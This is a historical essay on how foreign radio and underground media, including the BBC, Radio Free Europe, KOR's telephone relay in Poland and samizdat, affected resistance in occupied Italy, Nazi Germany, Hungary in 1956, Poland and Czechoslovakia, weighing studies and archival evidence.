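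The effect was also about two-thirds larger from four months before the liberation of a provincial capital until a month after it. Adding the months when the front was far away shrank the overall effect, which was then no longer statistically significant. This fits coordination, because an attack on a German column helps the Allies most when they are close enough to take advantage of it. It could also reflect persuasion, since people are easier to persuade when they expect to be freed soon.

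A better BBC signal was usually associated with a rise in reprisals, but the rise was much smaller in months when Allied aircraft bombed German-held infrastructure around a town. The researchers suggest that the BBC was warning partisans to keep away. The pattern is harder to explain by persuasion, because general encouragement to resist would have given partisans no particular reason to hold back in those months.

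Gagliarducci and colleagues also compare the BBC with fascist state radio and with the stations that the Allies ran from liberated Italian cities. They describe both as carrying only propaganda, so if propaganda moved people, these stations should have had an effect too. The estimated effects of both were positive but only marginally significant, and their signals varied less from month to month than the BBC's, which made any effect harder to detect. The description of the Allied stations is also wrong in at least one case. Radio Bari, in the south, broadcast about ten special messages a day to the partisans, such as "The mess tin is empty", on its programme *Italia Combatte*, according to Il Tascabile's *Parla Radio Bari*. Most were decoys meant to mislead fascist soldiers who were listening, but some were presumably real. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence on whether the BBC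 helped the resistance by coordinating partisans or by persuading listeners.

The last piece of evidence comes from the 1946 election, Italy's first free national vote after the war. Gagliarducci and colleagues found no link between a town's average BBC signal and its vote for the Communists, Socialists, Christian Democrats or monarchists, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. For the Communists, whose average share was only 17%, the margin of error was more than five percentage points in either direction for each decibel of signal. It is also unclear which party listeners persuaded by the BBC would have chosen, since the three largest had all opposed fascism.

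The equation can detect only differences between towns. If years of accurate bulletins had turned most of the country against Mussolini, and people had passed the news on to those with bad reception, opinion would have changed by much the same amount everywhere and the equation's term for each month would have absorbed the change. People probably did pass news on. Reprisals were also more common where neighbouring towns had better reception, though this could partly be because German troops punished whole districts. The study is therefore good evidence that the BBC helped partisans act, but much weaker evidence that it failed to persuade people.

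The result also depends on who was listening. Gagliarducci and colleagues suggest that organised brigades had already recruited most of the people willing to fight, and that these fighters gained more from tactical information than from propaganda. A coded phrase could tell them where to collect weapons, which most of the V campaign's listeners had lacked. Unlike a protest, a parachute drop did not require a crowd, only a small group who already knew one another and a one-sentence message from London.

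### The BBC's German audience

Germany is a useful comparison because it had many more radios than Italy but no partisan brigades. The Gestapo estimated that about one million Germans listened to the London Christmas programme of 1941. The BBC guessed that 10 to 15 million Germans were listening by 1944.

Adena and colleagues collected treason cases from 1943 and 1944 that came before the People's Court, whose judges the Nazis had chosen for their loyalty. The cases involved almost 2,000 defendants and ranged from defeatist remarks and leaflets to the plot to kill Hitler in July 1944. The researchers used each town's distance from the transmitters and the hills in between to calculate how well it could receive the BBC. They also wanted to know whether Allied bombing had made Germans more likely to resist. Because the Allies did not choose their targets at random, the researchers used changes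 in the wind, which were unrelated to local politics. Strong winds shortened the bombers' range and shifted attacks from distant towns to nearer ones.

In the latest version of the study, revised in April 2021, the BBC had little effect by itself. A one-standard-deviation improvement in reception was associated with only 0.32% more resistance. The BBC seems to have mattered more when combined with bombing. Where reception was best, doubling the tonnage of bombs led to about 8.3% more new cases, and where it was worst, bombing had almost no effect. Both findings are statistically fragile, as they are significant only at the 10% level. A summary slide in an early presentation, *Bombs, Broadcasts, and Betrayal at the Home Front* (2016), gives the opposite result, that bombing had more effect where BBC reception was weaker. The slide was probably a mistake, because the presentation's detailed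 results agree with the later version. *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII*, a plain-language account on VoxEU, describes radio as "not particularly effective on its own".

They think the combination worked by destroying people's belief in victory. German radio claimed the war was going well, the BBC reported that the Allies were winning, and people in a bombed city could see which was closer to the truth. A 1945 survey of 34 German cities by American researchers gives this some support. People in cities with better BBC reception were more likely to say they had thought German news was biased, although they were speaking to the victors.

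Treason trials are also an imperfect measure of resistance, because they include only what the police discovered. Adena and colleagues found that the estimated effect of bombing barely changed when they controlled for the number of arrests. But in Germany it was a crime to pass on foreign news or to say that the war was lost, so some of the extra cases in towns with good reception may have involved people who did little more than repeat what they had heard from London.

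No mass uprising followed in Germany. The Gestapo had left the organised opposition powerless before the war, and only scattered resistance had re-emerged since. Germans convinced by the BBC and the bombing that the war was lost usually had no brigade to join or coded phrase to wait for.

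## Radio Free Europe and the Hungarian uprising of 1956

The Hungarian uprising began in Budapest on 23 October 1956 as a protest against Communist rule, and Soviet troops crushed it early in November. According to *The Spirit of Radio* (Brown, 2018), a study of how Hungarians listened to foreign stations, about 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting and another 193,000, roughly 2% of the population, fled to the West. Unlike most wartime Germans who believed the BBC, Hungarians had a mass uprising to join, but no army was coming to help them. Critics soon accused Radio Free Europe of having told them that an army would come.

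### An American station with Hungarian voices

Radio Free Europe belonged to the National Committee for a Free Europe, which a group of prominent Americans founded in 1949. The station began broadcasting in the summer of 1950, for half an hour a day from a small transmitter near Frankfurt. The committee claimed to be private and asked the American public for donations, but most of its money came secretly from the CIA, which continued funding it until 1971. *Radio Free Europe's Impact on the Kremlin in the Hungarian Crisis* (Granville, 2004) quotes a memo in which the committee's incoming president put the CIA's share of the station's $21 million budget for 1956 at $16 million. The secret was kept well enough that the political scientist Holt, who had interviewed the station's managers, described the station as a private organisation in the 1958 study *Radio Free Europe*.

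Radio Free Europe was five stations, one for each country it broadcast to. Hungarian exiles in Munich wrote and read the programmes of the Voice of Free Hungary, which by 1956 broadcast news, music and sport for more than 18 hours a day. Americans in New York and Munich issued written "guidances" on policy but did not approve scripts before broadcast. The guidances were cautious. In one from September 1952, the Americans warned that "not one word" of that year's American campaign speeches about liberating Eastern Europe should encourage listeners to resist in the hope of Western support. Johnson (2006) quotes it in *Setting the Record Straight*, a detailed defence of the station. Johnson had spent nearly half his career at Radio Free Europe and its successor and was still a consultant there, though he had no connection with it in 1956.

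The committee also sent leaflets by balloon, dropping more than 100 million copies of 29 leaflets over Hungary between March 1954 and March 1956. In the autumn of 1954 it began Operation Focus, a radio and leaflet campaign that urged Hungarians to press for twelve demands, such as higher wages and freedom of speech, through legal bodies such as local councils. The balloons also carried stickers with the number 12, and 12s appeared all over the country, much as Vs had in occupied Europe. The campaign put pressure on the prime minister, Imre Nagy, a Communist who was already trying to relax the party's hold on farming and produce more consumer goods. His government protested to Washington, and in 1955 party hardliners pushed him out. Granville thinks Operation Focus helped the hardliners, though her evidence is mostly the timing.

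Many Hungarians were wary of the station. Brown read interviews with refugees and found that people of all classes disliked its shrill tone, and that the better educated often preferred the BBC. A farm worker who had heard the same tone from his own government said, "They want us to believe so badly, perhaps it's not true." Hungarians often listened in groups, compared stations and argued about the news at work and over meals. Brown calls this a "shadow public sphere", a political debate out of the state's hearing. During the uprising, however, people relied heavily on Radio Free Europe. In a survey of 1,000 refugees in Austria, 90% had listened to foreign radio, and 81% of those had often listened to Radio Free Europe, compared with 67% for the Voice of America and the BBC.

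### What the station broadcast

Researchers can check what Radio Free Europe broadcast because recordings made at the transmitters survived in a German archive. Hungary's national library has put all of the station's Hungarian programmes from 22 October to 12 November 1956 online with transcripts, according to RFE/RL's *RFE And The Hungarian Revolution* (2016).

On 23 October, students marched through Budapest and crowds called for Nagy's return and the withdrawal of Soviet troops. The secret police fired on them. That night the party leader, Ernő Gerő, asked Moscow for help, and by morning Soviet tanks were in the city and Nagy was prime minister. The authorities stopped jamming foreign stations on 24 October. That day Radio Free Europe repeatedly urged Hungarian soldiers and police not to shoot at the rebels.

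From 25 October the station attacked Nagy because its staff believed he had called in the Soviet tanks. Andor Gellért, its chief Hungarian editor, called this one of the greatest acts of treachery in the country's history and said Nagy had "covered his hands in Hungarian blood". Nagy had not made the original request, although according to two Soviet leaders in Budapest he did ask for reinforcements on 25 October. Most Western observers made the same mistake as the station, and Gerő had encouraged it.

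Meanwhile rebels had taken over radio stations in provincial towns. Most had weak transmitters, so Radio Free Europe set up a unit in Vienna to listen to them and repeated their news and demands to the whole country. The American government had approved this, but on 28 October the station's Munich office told its New York office that it was repeating only the parts it thought matched the rebels' "genuine demands". The New York office replied with its own list of eight conditions that it thought the rebels would accept, including free elections, the end of the secret police and Hungary's departure from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. The Munich office broadcast the list in full the next day.

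In the last days of October the station also gave military advice. A commentator named Borsányi, who broadcast as "Colonel Bell", explained how to cut railway and telephone lines and suggested that the Soviets could bring in at most about four divisions. A freelance contributor described how to make a petrol bomb. On 1 November, when most of the fighting had stopped, another commentator told Hungarians to keep their weapons.

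By then the rebels seemed to have won. On 30 October Nagy had endorsed a return to a multi-party system, and on 1 November he announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact and become neutral. But Soviet leaders had decided on 31 October to invade again, and at dawn on 4 November their troops attacked Budapest. Later that day Zoltán Thury, an editor in Munich, read out an article from the *Observer*, a London newspaper. It predicted that if Hungarians held out for three or four days, the pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible. Thury added that in Western capitals "a practical manifestation of Western sympathy is expected at any hour".

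### Did the station start the revolt or promise help?

Johnson, Granville, Holt and Brown disagree about much, but none of them thinks Radio Free Europe started the revolt. Johnson found no programme before 23 October that called for an insurrection, and the ones he cites advocated gradual reform. When interviewers asked refugees in Austria what had caused the uprising, nobody named Western radio. The station did report that summer's riots in the Polish city of Poznań and the success of Poland's new leader, Władysław Gomułka, in standing up to Moscow that October. The news of Gomułka's success was true, and it may well have made Hungarians bolder.

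The charge that the station promised an American rescue rests largely on Thury's broadcast. Johnson counts it as the only such programme among more than 500 in a month, and thinks it should never have aired. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, later wrote that three Hungarian-speaking employees had listened to all the tapes from 23 October to 4 November and found no promise of outside military intervention. The CIA funded the station, so it was not a neutral judge, but West Germany's government also rejected the charge after its own review. Chancellor Adenauer did say that some remarks had been open to misinterpretation.

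Johnson's count of one is probably too low if it is meant to include hints. On 28 October a commentator argued that the United Nations had the right and the duty to intervene. The next day Katalin Hunyadi reported that Hungarians and Americans in Cleveland were giving their names because they wanted to go and fight the Soviets. Granville quotes this as an example of irresponsible broadcasting. Johnson cites what seems to be the same report as good journalism, but mentions only that the crowd called for help for the Hungarian people. Neither broadcast promised that an American army would come, but both could have encouraged a listener who hoped for one.

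### Did it ruin Nagy's chances?

Even Johnson says that the attacks on Nagy "cannot be justified by any standard". The attacks also broke the station's own rules, since a guidance of 28 October had told staff to leave the choice of leaders to Hungarians. New York did not object until 2 November, partly because it was slow to learn what Munich was broadcasting. Only one of the American managers spoke Hungarian, and the exiles were further to the right than most people in Hungary. According to routing slips attached to the CIA's *Rethinking the Role of Free Europe Committee and Radio Free Europe* (1956), the committee in New York had also failed to forward some of the agency's guidances to Munich.

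Granville argues that the broadcasts probably contributed to the Soviet decision to invade. In her account, they turned Hungarians against Nagy, and Moscow then concluded that he had lost control. On 27 October the KGB chief, Ivan Serov, reported that notices calling Nagy a traitor had appeared in Budapest overnight, two days after Radio Free Europe had made the same accusation. She also thinks the station alarmed Soviet leaders by spreading local demands to leave the Warsaw Pact. She thinks it pushed Nagy to dissolve the secret police as well, which left Soviet troops as the only force that could restore Communist control.

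Granville admits that she has no "smoking gun". People in Budapest could have called Nagy a traitor without prompting from Radio Free Europe, because he had become prime minister as Soviet tanks entered the city. The clearest mention of foreign radio in the Soviet leaders' notes is a complaint from a Hungarian Communist on 2 November, two days after they had decided to invade. On the day of the decision, Khrushchev said that if they left Hungary, the West would see it as weakness and attack. The leaders also had their own envoys in Budapest to tell them about the demands for free elections and neutrality. The broadcasts may have made the already nervous leaders slightly more so, but they seem unlikely to have changed the decision.

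Some critics think the station should have backed Nagy, as it had quietly backed Gomułka. Johnson replies that Gomułka controlled a functioning party and government, while in Hungary power was passing to people in the streets who wanted much more than reformed Communism. His argument is a good reason to doubt that friendlier broadcasts would have saved Nagy, whom the new government later executed, but it does not excuse calling him a murderer on the basis of a false report.

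### Did it prolong the fighting?

Johnson says that no programme urged Hungarians to go on fighting the Soviet army, though listeners could easily have taken some that way. This is a very narrow reading of "urged", since Borsányi gave the rebels instructions and at least a reason to continue. He told them that if they set up a central command and kept fighting, they could greatly influence the debate on Hungary in the UN Security Council.

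On 20 November, before anyone had reviewed the broadcasts systematically, Dulles sent President Eisenhower a four-page report. He wrote that the broadcasts had generally followed American policy but had gone "somewhat beyond specific guidances" by identifying with the rebels' aims and giving them tactical advice. In December William Griffith, the station's American political adviser in Munich, finished a fuller review of 308 programmes, about 70% of the non-news output. He gave 171 of them an A or B and 56 a D or F, and concluded that the tone had been overexcited. Although Griffith was judging his own station, he had little reason to invent so many failures.

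Nobody knows how many people fought longer because of the radio, and the refugee survey did not include the question. Holt met one man who fought on because of a broadcast. After the second Soviet attack, he was hiding in a Budapest basement when he heard on Radio Free Europe that the UN had decided to send a delegation. He thought of Korea, where American troops had fought under the UN flag, and went back out with his rifle. Another fighter told Johnson that they had been too busy fighting to listen to the radio.

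### Hearing a promise that nobody made

In the survey of refugees, half said American broadcasts had given them the impression that the United States was willing to fight to save Hungary. Holt reports that 38% got the opposite impression. A later Hoover Institution article gives the share who expected the United States to fight as "nearly 40 percent", probably by confusing the two figures. The refugees were looking back on a defeat, when many people felt betrayed, and the question also covered the Voice of America. Even so, half is a large share, given how hard it is to find such a promise on the tapes.

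Other stations may have contributed. Radio Madrid told Hungarians to keep fighting, saying that Western volunteers were gathering at the border, and a Russian exile station in Germany claimed that Hungarian veterans were preparing to join them. Dozens of stations were on the air and reception was poor, so listeners could not always tell which one they were hearing. Gyula Borbándi, who worked for Radio Free Europe at the time, thought that bad reception also let many people hear what they wanted to hear.

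The station's broadcasters blurred the line between Hungary and the West. On 4 November Imre Mikes, speaking from Munich, said that "we" were fighting against Moscow's despotism and spoke of "the barricades on which we are shedding our blood". Mikes was a Hungarian talking to Hungarians, but his listeners knew that Americans backed the station and could take his passion as a sign of what Americans intended to do.

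The Americans' efforts also gave listeners reason to expect help. The novelist James Michener, whom Holt quotes, interviewed a refugee who had picked up an aluminium medal dropped by balloon and inscribed "All the Free World for the Hungarians". The refugee wondered why a country that could send medals could not send supplies by parachute if a revolution started. The quotation is suspiciously polished, but the reasoning is plausible, since the Americans seemed unlikely to spend so much for six years on people they meant to abandon.

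Much of the false hope probably came from accurate news. The station reported real rallies in New York, food collections in Dublin and blood donations in Munich. Suppose a listener initially sees a 10% chance that the United States will send troops, and thinks a report of Western sympathy is twice as likely if troops are coming as if they are not. One report should raise the chance to about 18%. If the listener hears five and treats each as separate evidence, it rises to 78%. But the rallies and the blood donations came from the same public feeling, so after the first report the others add little evidence about what the American government will do.

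The absence of an army was hard to report as news because there was no event to describe. The station broadcast Eisenhower's statement that he did not see new Eastern European governments as potential military allies, but this was much less direct than saying that no help would come. A BBC commentator was blunter: "We cannot intervene directly in the battle because that would mean World War".

Johnson argues that Radio Free Europe could not have said on Washington's behalf that the West would not intervene militarily unless Western leaders had said so first. That is true of an official announcement, but the station's commentators could have given it as their own assessment. One of the station's guidances had stated in March 1956 that there was no likelihood of Western military action to free Eastern Europe. On 9 November, when everyone already knew what had happened in Budapest, its Polish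 service told Poles that the United States was too far away to protect them effectively from a Soviet attack.

### Agreeing on something false

Radio Free Europe probably helped Hungarians learn what others in the country wanted. A rebel in Győr, in the west, could hear from the station that students in Miskolc, in the north-east, had drawn up similar demands. Brown thinks the station served its listeners better by relaying local stations than it had when it kept to American policy. People could often see who else was listening, too. János Berecz, a party historian who had long defended the Soviet crackdown, recalled a radio "in practically every window". He had reasons to exaggerate the station's influence, but Brown's interviews also describe people listening together.

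The same habits could spread a mistake. If three neighbours hear a report from Cleveland and each decides that the Americans are coming, each may take the others' confidence as confirmation, although all three got the idea from one radio. Their false belief then feels to them just like shared knowledge.

When people expect their neighbours to join a protest, the expectation can make itself come true. A belief that the American army was coming could not bring American troops to Hungary, even if every Hungarian shared it and knew that the others did too. Yet both beliefs make victory look more likely to somebody deciding whether to pick up a rifle.

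In 1957 the station replaced the head of its Hungarian service and dismissed thirteen of its staff, including Thury. It also stopped giving tactical advice and reviewed its programmes more closely after they went out. These changes addressed the broadcasts that had broken its rules, but did much less about accurate reports of demonstrations of support, which could also raise hopes. If the station had left those reports out, it would itself have been censoring the news.

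## Radio Free Europe and the opposition in Poland and Czechoslovakia, 1976–89

In the late 1970s, opposition groups in Poland began using Radio Free Europe to spread news within the country. They collected reports of arrests and strikes and sent them abroad, and the station's Polish service in Munich broadcast them across Poland. Hungarian rebels had done something similar with captured transmitters in 1956, but only for about two weeks. The Poles, who had no transmitters, relied mainly on the telephone and kept it up for years. In November 1989, as the protests that ended Communist rule in Czechoslovakia were beginning, a false report of a student's death spread there in the same way.

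Before the opposition organised itself, Radio Free Europe got much of its Polish news by listening to Polish state radio. This worked only when a state announcer accidentally revealed something. In December 1970, when the army shot at protesting workers on the Baltic coast, the first hint came from Radio Gdańsk. Radio Free Europe reported the unrest to the whole country within 30 minutes, according to Johnson (2017) in *To Monitor and be Monitored*.

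### Jacek Kuroń's telephone

In June 1976 workers in Radom and at the Ursus tractor factory near Warsaw went on strike against price rises, and courts gave some of them harsh sentences. That September a small group of intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR, from its Polish initials) to help the workers and their families with money and lawyers. KOR worked openly, and Wujec (2015) recalls in *Robotnik* that its members gave out their home addresses and telephone numbers.

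Soon afterwards one of the founders, Jacek Kuroń, rang Aleksander Smolar, a Polish émigré at a French university, and told him to get ready to take down every word. Kuroń chose France because Poles could dial it directly before they could dial Britain. In *Becoming an unofficial press office for Poland's democratic opposition*, Smolar remembers his legs almost giving way at the risk Kuroń was taking. Smolar wired a tape recorder to his telephone, spent hours transcribing the calls, and read the text by phone to Radio Free Europe and the Voice of America. His brother Eugeniusz, who worked for the BBC's Polish section, did the same in London.

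Polish law did not expressly forbid people to tell foreigners the local news, and KOR took advantage of this. Anyone the police seized in the street was supposed to shout out their name and telephone number, and after their release to ring Kuroń before their family. Semelin quotes Kuroń's memoirs, which claim that Radio Free Europe broadcast news of arrests every hour and that a person it had named "could almost always expect to be released". Once, when Kuroń was under arrest, a policeman consoled him by saying that his wife had already told the station. The police might have released many of these people anyway, but they could no longer make someone disappear without publicity.

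### How a strike in Lublin reached the whole country

On 1 July 1980 the Polish government raised food prices again, and strikes broke out in one town after another. The secret police were tapping Kuroń's telephone, and the historian Friszke uses their summaries in *Telefon Jacka Kuronia* to trace what happened to news of the strikes.

On 17 July a Reuters correspondent told Kuroń that workers in Lublin, in eastern Poland, had stopped work. Kuroń checked with Anna Samolińska, a contact there, before passing the news to Eugeniusz Smolar in London. By the next day about 18,000 people were on strike, including the city's transport workers, and Kuroń was briefing half a dozen Western news organisations. Radio Free Europe then broadcast the news in Polish, a process that usually took less than a day. According to Lipski, in *KOR monitors the strikes*, people who turned on a foreign station in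 the evening heard about strikes that had begun that morning.

The hardest part of reporting on the 1980 strikes in Lublin was finding out what was happening inside the factories, because strikers suspected that anyone asking questions worked for the police. They were less wary of young women, so women from the city's opposition groups waited at the gates when the shifts changed. Onyszkiewicz, who coordinated the work for KOR, describes in *Strajki w Lublinie w 1980 roku* (2015) phoning Kuroń from a telephone box with what they learned. Once, a state press official told Western journalists that the strike at Lublin's locomotive depot was over, but Onyszkiewicz could see from the telephone box an engine still standing on a viaduct. The journalists drove to Lublin and found that the strike was still on. Much the same happened in Chełm, and he says that by August reporters had stopped asking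 the authorities.

In earlier protests, strikers had marched into the streets partly to let others know that they were on strike, and some had died there. Now, Kuroń explains in *The role of Robotnik during the strikes*, they could ring KOR and stay inside. Workers elsewhere also learned what to ask for. Onyszkiewicz says that the radios best suited to foreign stations sold out, and that strikers in different places repeated, word for word, demands they could have known only from the radio. The identical wording is some of the best evidence that the broadcasts had an effect, since high meat prices might explain similar demands but not identical ones. The news was also encouraging, because managers in the engineering industry often gave in at once, so a report of a strike was likely to include news of a pay rise.

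KOR was careful with facts because one bad mistake could have lost it the trust of both the strikers and the stations. Lipski says it missed at most 5% of the strikes, judging by records Solidarity compiled later. Once KOR raised the alarm about a missing worker, who turned up drunk outside his home the next morning. KOR nervously rang Eugeniusz Smolar to withdraw the report. According to Onyszkiewicz, the BBC was so impressed that it decided to broadcast KOR's reports without a second source, which it very rarely did.

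But KOR also chose what the country would hear. After someone in Chełm poured paint over a monument to the Polish and Soviet armies, a colleague of Kuroń's wanted to tell Radio Free Europe. By the colleague's account, Kuroń refused because he thought the story would provoke Moscow. When shipyard workers in Gdańsk went on strike in August, their early demands included better food supplies and higher pay. Kuroń and another KOR member agreed to emphasise the release of political prisoners and the replacement of the official trade unions when they talked to correspondents. These were real demands, but the emphasis made the strike sound somewhat more political to listeners than it was.

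### Gdańsk, with the lines cut

Bogdan Borusewicz planned the strike at Gdańsk's Lenin Shipyard so secretly that he did not even tell Kuroń. It began early on 14 August 1980. Kuroń heard about it that morning from Alina Pieńkowska, a shipyard nurse, who described what she could see from her window. Radio Free Europe reported it the same evening, and the strikers put up a large aerial to hear the station better.

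The next day the authorities cut the telephone lines between Gdańsk and the rest of Poland. In Warsaw the police left Kuroń's line connected but broke off calls as soon as anyone mentioned the strike, so he used his neighbours' telephones. On 17 August Konrad Bieliński, a KOR activist, brought the strikers' 21 demands from Gdańsk and dictated them by telephone to Adam Michnik, another KOR member, whose calls the police were not interrupting. Michnik took them to Kuroń's flat, and foreign correspondents had them that evening.

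On 20 August the police arrested Kuroń, Michnik and several others. The number of workplaces that had joined the Gdańsk committee still rose from 253 that day to 388 three days later, which suggests that the strikes did not depend on Kuroń's telephone. By then Western journalists were inside the shipyard and could report for themselves. The strikers also sent couriers to other towns with leaflets and tapes of the negotiations. The historian Lawrence Goodwyn, whom Semelin cites, thinks these couriers mattered most, because they could explain in detail how to join the committee. On 31 August the government accepted an independent trade union, which became Solidarity.

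### The underground press

KOR typed its first communiqués ten carbon copies at a time, according to Skorzynski (2011). The committee soon switched to duplicating machines and sometimes paid professional printers to work for it secretly. Semelin points out that printing had a drawback, because people who receive a printed text may just read it instead of retyping it and becoming accomplices. But KOR wanted to reach workers, few of whom had typewriters.

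KOR's main titles were an information bulletin, the journal *Głos* ("The Voice") and *Robotnik* ("The Worker"), which came out every two weeks. An underground publishing house, Nowa, opened in 1977. About 10,000 copies of KOR's *Charter of Workers' Rights* circulated from 1979, and *Robotnik* was printing more than 20,000 copies by 1980. On a typewriter, making ten copies at a time, someone would have had to type each issue more than 2,000 times to produce that many. Onyszkiewicz remembers a print run of about 40,000 for the issues published during the July strikes.

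Underground papers could print instructions too long for a news bulletin. A leaflet from *Robotnik* called *How to Strike* told workers to demand a fixed sum, because a percentage rise favours the best paid. It also told them to elect a delegate from each section and get a written promise that nobody would suffer for taking part. If the director refused to negotiate, the delegates were to become a strike committee and everyone was to stop work but stay in the factory. The underground press also helped the radio, since many people who rang KOR about a strike had copied its telephone numbers from one of these papers.

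Some help came from abroad. Wikipedia's *Workers' Defence Committee*, which is not the strongest source, says that KOR raised money from sales of its publications, support groups in Paris and London, and grants. Polish émigrés near Paris had been printing their journal *Kultura* on very thin paper since 1952 so that travellers could smuggle it into Poland. In 1970 a Polish court sent members of a mountaineering club to prison for three to four years for trying to bring copies across the Tatra mountains. Many Poles first heard of the journal through the trial.

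### Martial law

While Solidarity was legal, the station no longer had to rely on Kuroń's telephone. The union had about 10 million members, and its press agency sent daily reports to Munich by telex, a teleprinter network. *All the Telephone and Telex Lines are Disconnected* (Pál, 2021) traces these messages up to the last one, which arrived at 1.45 am on 13 December 1981. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, Poland's prime minister and party leader, had just imposed martial law. The sender wrote "I am afraid" and reported that the police were rounding up activists.

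The police arrested more than 3,000 people that night, and soon arrested most of Solidarity's journalists too. The army cut all private telephone and telex lines. Western news agencies could still send reports by cable until the authorities cut that off in the middle of the week. The authorities later let correspondents use a single censored telex line, but only to repeat Polish state media reports. "Little is known for certain" became the most common phrase in Radio Free Europe's reports.

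Martial law kept news from reaching the station, which jamming had never done. The station went back to monitoring state radio and also used reports from people leaving the country, including train passengers arriving in Vienna and a Swedish boxing team. On Monday Western reporters described quiet streets and people queueing for food. News of strikes arrived later in the week, partly from Radio Warsaw. At the Wujek coal mine in Silesia, special police had shot nine miners dead. A Dutch lorry driver put the casualties there at 66 and the state media admitted to seven, and the station in Munich could not easily tell which figure was closer to the truth.

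The Soviet Union resumed jamming the Voice of America, the BBC and West Germany's Deutsche Welle during the Gdańsk strike, after a break of some years, according to Cold War Radio Museum's *Soviet Union Resumes Jamming of Voice of America Over Solidarity Trade Union*. Jamming of Radio Free Europe had never stopped. It is unclear how much more jamming Polish listeners faced under martial law, but it did not silence the stations. On a visit in 1985, Semelin found that almost all opponents of the government listened regularly. Jamming of Polish-language programmes ended on 1 January 1988. That July, Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported, Polish state radio decided to broadcast some of Radio Free Europe's programmes itself, so that listeners could "form their own opinion" of the station.

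### The Pope, the shipyard and Moscow

Several things other than foreign broadcasts could explain the rise of Solidarity. In June 1979 Pope John Paul II visited his native Poland and drew 300,000 people to a mass in Warsaw and close to a million to his farewell at Jasna Góra. State television hid the crowds by filming him among trees, clouds and nuns, but the people there could see how many others had come, and knew that the others could see it too. People listening to the radio alone at home could not get this common knowledge from a broadcast. The Church did not lead the strikes, however. In August 1980 Cardinal Wyszyński gave a sermon so moderate that state television showed all of it, and the strikers assumed that the censor had cut it.

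Price rises set off the protests of 1970, 1976 and 1980, but economic trouble does not explain why the strikers of 1980 stayed in their factories and demanded a union. Some historians credit the workers, who remembered the shootings of 1970, and others credit KOR's advice. Semelin reasonably thinks both mattered.

Comparing Lublin with Gdańsk helps to separate the effect of the radio from that of workplace organisation. Strikers in both cities could hear the same stations and had the same link to Kuroń, but only those in Gdańsk formed a committee uniting many workplaces. Onyszkiewicz, who had good reason to exaggerate the radio's role, thinks Gdańsk got further because activists there had spent years building a free trade union group. The Gdańsk strikers also started a month later and could learn from Lublin. The broadcasts were probably most important in July, when the strikes were scattered,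 and less important once the shipyard had its own couriers.

Soviet policy probably mattered more than the radio to how the conflict ended. In 1981, when Moscow was losing patience with Poland, Jaruzelski crushed Solidarity, a union of 10 million people, even though Radio Free Europe was broadcasting its news every day. In 1989, with Mikhail Gorbachev leading the Soviet Union, Poland's Communists gave up power peacefully. The end of jamming may have helped a little, but Poles had already been hearing the station for decades.

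### The student who had not died

On 17 November 1989, eight days after the Berlin Wall fell, riot police in Prague beat students marching in memory of Jan Opletal, a student killed by the Nazis 50 years earlier. The next day Drahomíra Dražská, who had been hurt there, said the police had beaten her friend Martin Šmíd to death. Petr Payne, a Protestant pastor, taped her story that evening and took it to Petr Uhl, who ran an underground news agency. In an interview in *O mrtvole z Národní* (Motýl, 2009), Payne says the people who heard her had just seen the violence themselves and had no reason to doubt her. Foreign correspondents were already asking Uhl whether anyone had died, and he told them her story.

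Reuters and the Voice of America (VOA) ran the report of Šmid's death. VOA says that a major news agency had confirmed it. If that was Reuters, the confirmation was not independent, because Reuters had also got the story from Uhl. Radio Free Europe required two sources for such news. Its staff phoned around Prague until they found a second one, and the station broadcast the story on 18 November, according to RFE/RL's *Unraveling The Šmid Death Story*, by a former director of the station. By then activists in Prague were discussing the tape, so the second source may well have been repeating the first.

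The government denied the story that Martin Šmíd was dead on Sunday the 19th, on television and over loudspeakers in Wenceslas Square, and the police arrested Uhl. American diplomats spoke to Šmíd's mother, who said that he was not even injured, according to the U.S. Embassy's *Prague Embassy cable, Demonstrations Continue Over Weekend in Prague* (1989). Hoping to get Uhl released, his wife and Payne drove Dražská to the address she had given for the Šmíds. Another family lived there, and Dražská burst into tears and admitted that she had made it all up. VOA corrected its report on the air. Two mathematics students were called Martin Šmíd, and one of them repeatedly had to deny on radio and television that he was dead, according to Memory of Nations' *RNDr., PhD Martin Šmíd*.

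Nobody has established why Dražská invented the death, and a commission set up by Václav Havel, the dissident who became president that December, reached no firm conclusion. A secret policeman, Ludvík Zifčák, had lain in the street pretending to be unconscious, and *Martin Šmíd*, from the Czech state research institute ÚSTR, suggests that this may have inspired the story. Payne doubts that anyone planned the story, since it depended on chance meetings and on a tape recorder with nearly flat batteries.

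The head of VOA's Czechoslovak service said that the broadcast mobilised the whole country. It probably brought more people out, because many who distrusted dissidents saw students as innocent. But on 18 November students and actors were already calling for a strike over the police violence, which was real. The Independent puts the number of injured students at about 500. On 20 November the American embassy, which by then doubted that Šmíd was dead, still expected the demonstrations to grow.

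The government's denial was true but did little to change people's minds. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that the police killed a student, and thinks the government would deny 95% of real killings and every invented one. The denial should lower the listener's confidence only to about 79%. People were readier to believe foreign stations, which were usually reliable, as was Uhl, so a false story could spread from one witness to the whole country in a day or so. KOR had gained trust by withdrawing its report of the missing worker within hours, but in Prague the correction came after people had acted on the news.

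Jan Urban, a dissident journalist who helped spread the false report of a death, discussed it twenty years later in The New York Times' *Celebrating Revolution With Roots in a Rumor* (2009). He was ashamed of it as a professional blunder, but said he had "no regrets" because it helped end Communism. A radio station could not safely take that view, because listeners who knew that it did would have reason to doubt its next report of a death, even if it was true.

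## Soviet samizdat and the Chronicle of Current Events

Samizdat, the uncensored writing that Soviet readers copied for one another, circulated mostly between the mid-1950s and the mid-1980s. Its best-known periodical, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, reported on political trials, prison camps and other abuses from 1968 to 1982. The people who made the *Chronicle* depended on typewriters and trusted friends, while KOR in Poland had Jacek Kuroń's telephone and soon had duplicating machines.

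The word *samizdat* joins the Russian for "self" to a short form of "publishing house". Maryniak explains in *Samizdat Today* that it began as a joke mocking Gosizdat, the State Publishing House. The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky said that he wrote, edited, censored, published and distributed samizdat himself, and then went to jail for it.

### Six copies at a time

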